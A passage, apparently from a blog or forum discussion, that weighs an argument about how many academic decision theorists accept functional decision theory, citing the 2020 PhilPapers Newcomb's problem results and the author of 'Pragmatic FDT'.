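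The objection also doesn't refute omnizoid's narrower claim, which counted only *academic* decision theorists. A philosopher at an AI company who never publishes on decision theory wouldn't change that number. But the objection does weaken omnizoid's inference that FDT must be wrong because nearly every relevant expert rejects it after long consideration. Only a handful of philosophers have published a detailed assessment of FDT. Most of the others have never said in print what they think of it, and they may not have considered it for long, or at all.

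No survey shows how many decision theorists accept FDT, because the PhilPapers question covers only whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem. About ten of the 48 decision theorists in the 2020 survey chose one box. Any followers of FDT would probably be among those ten, but so would followers of EDT, which has had defenders in philosophy for decades.

The one possible exception to the count of zero is the self-described "just barely" published decision theorist who wrote *Pragmatic FDT*. Counting that person means accepting a minimal publication record and a version of FDT that sometimes falls back on CDT.
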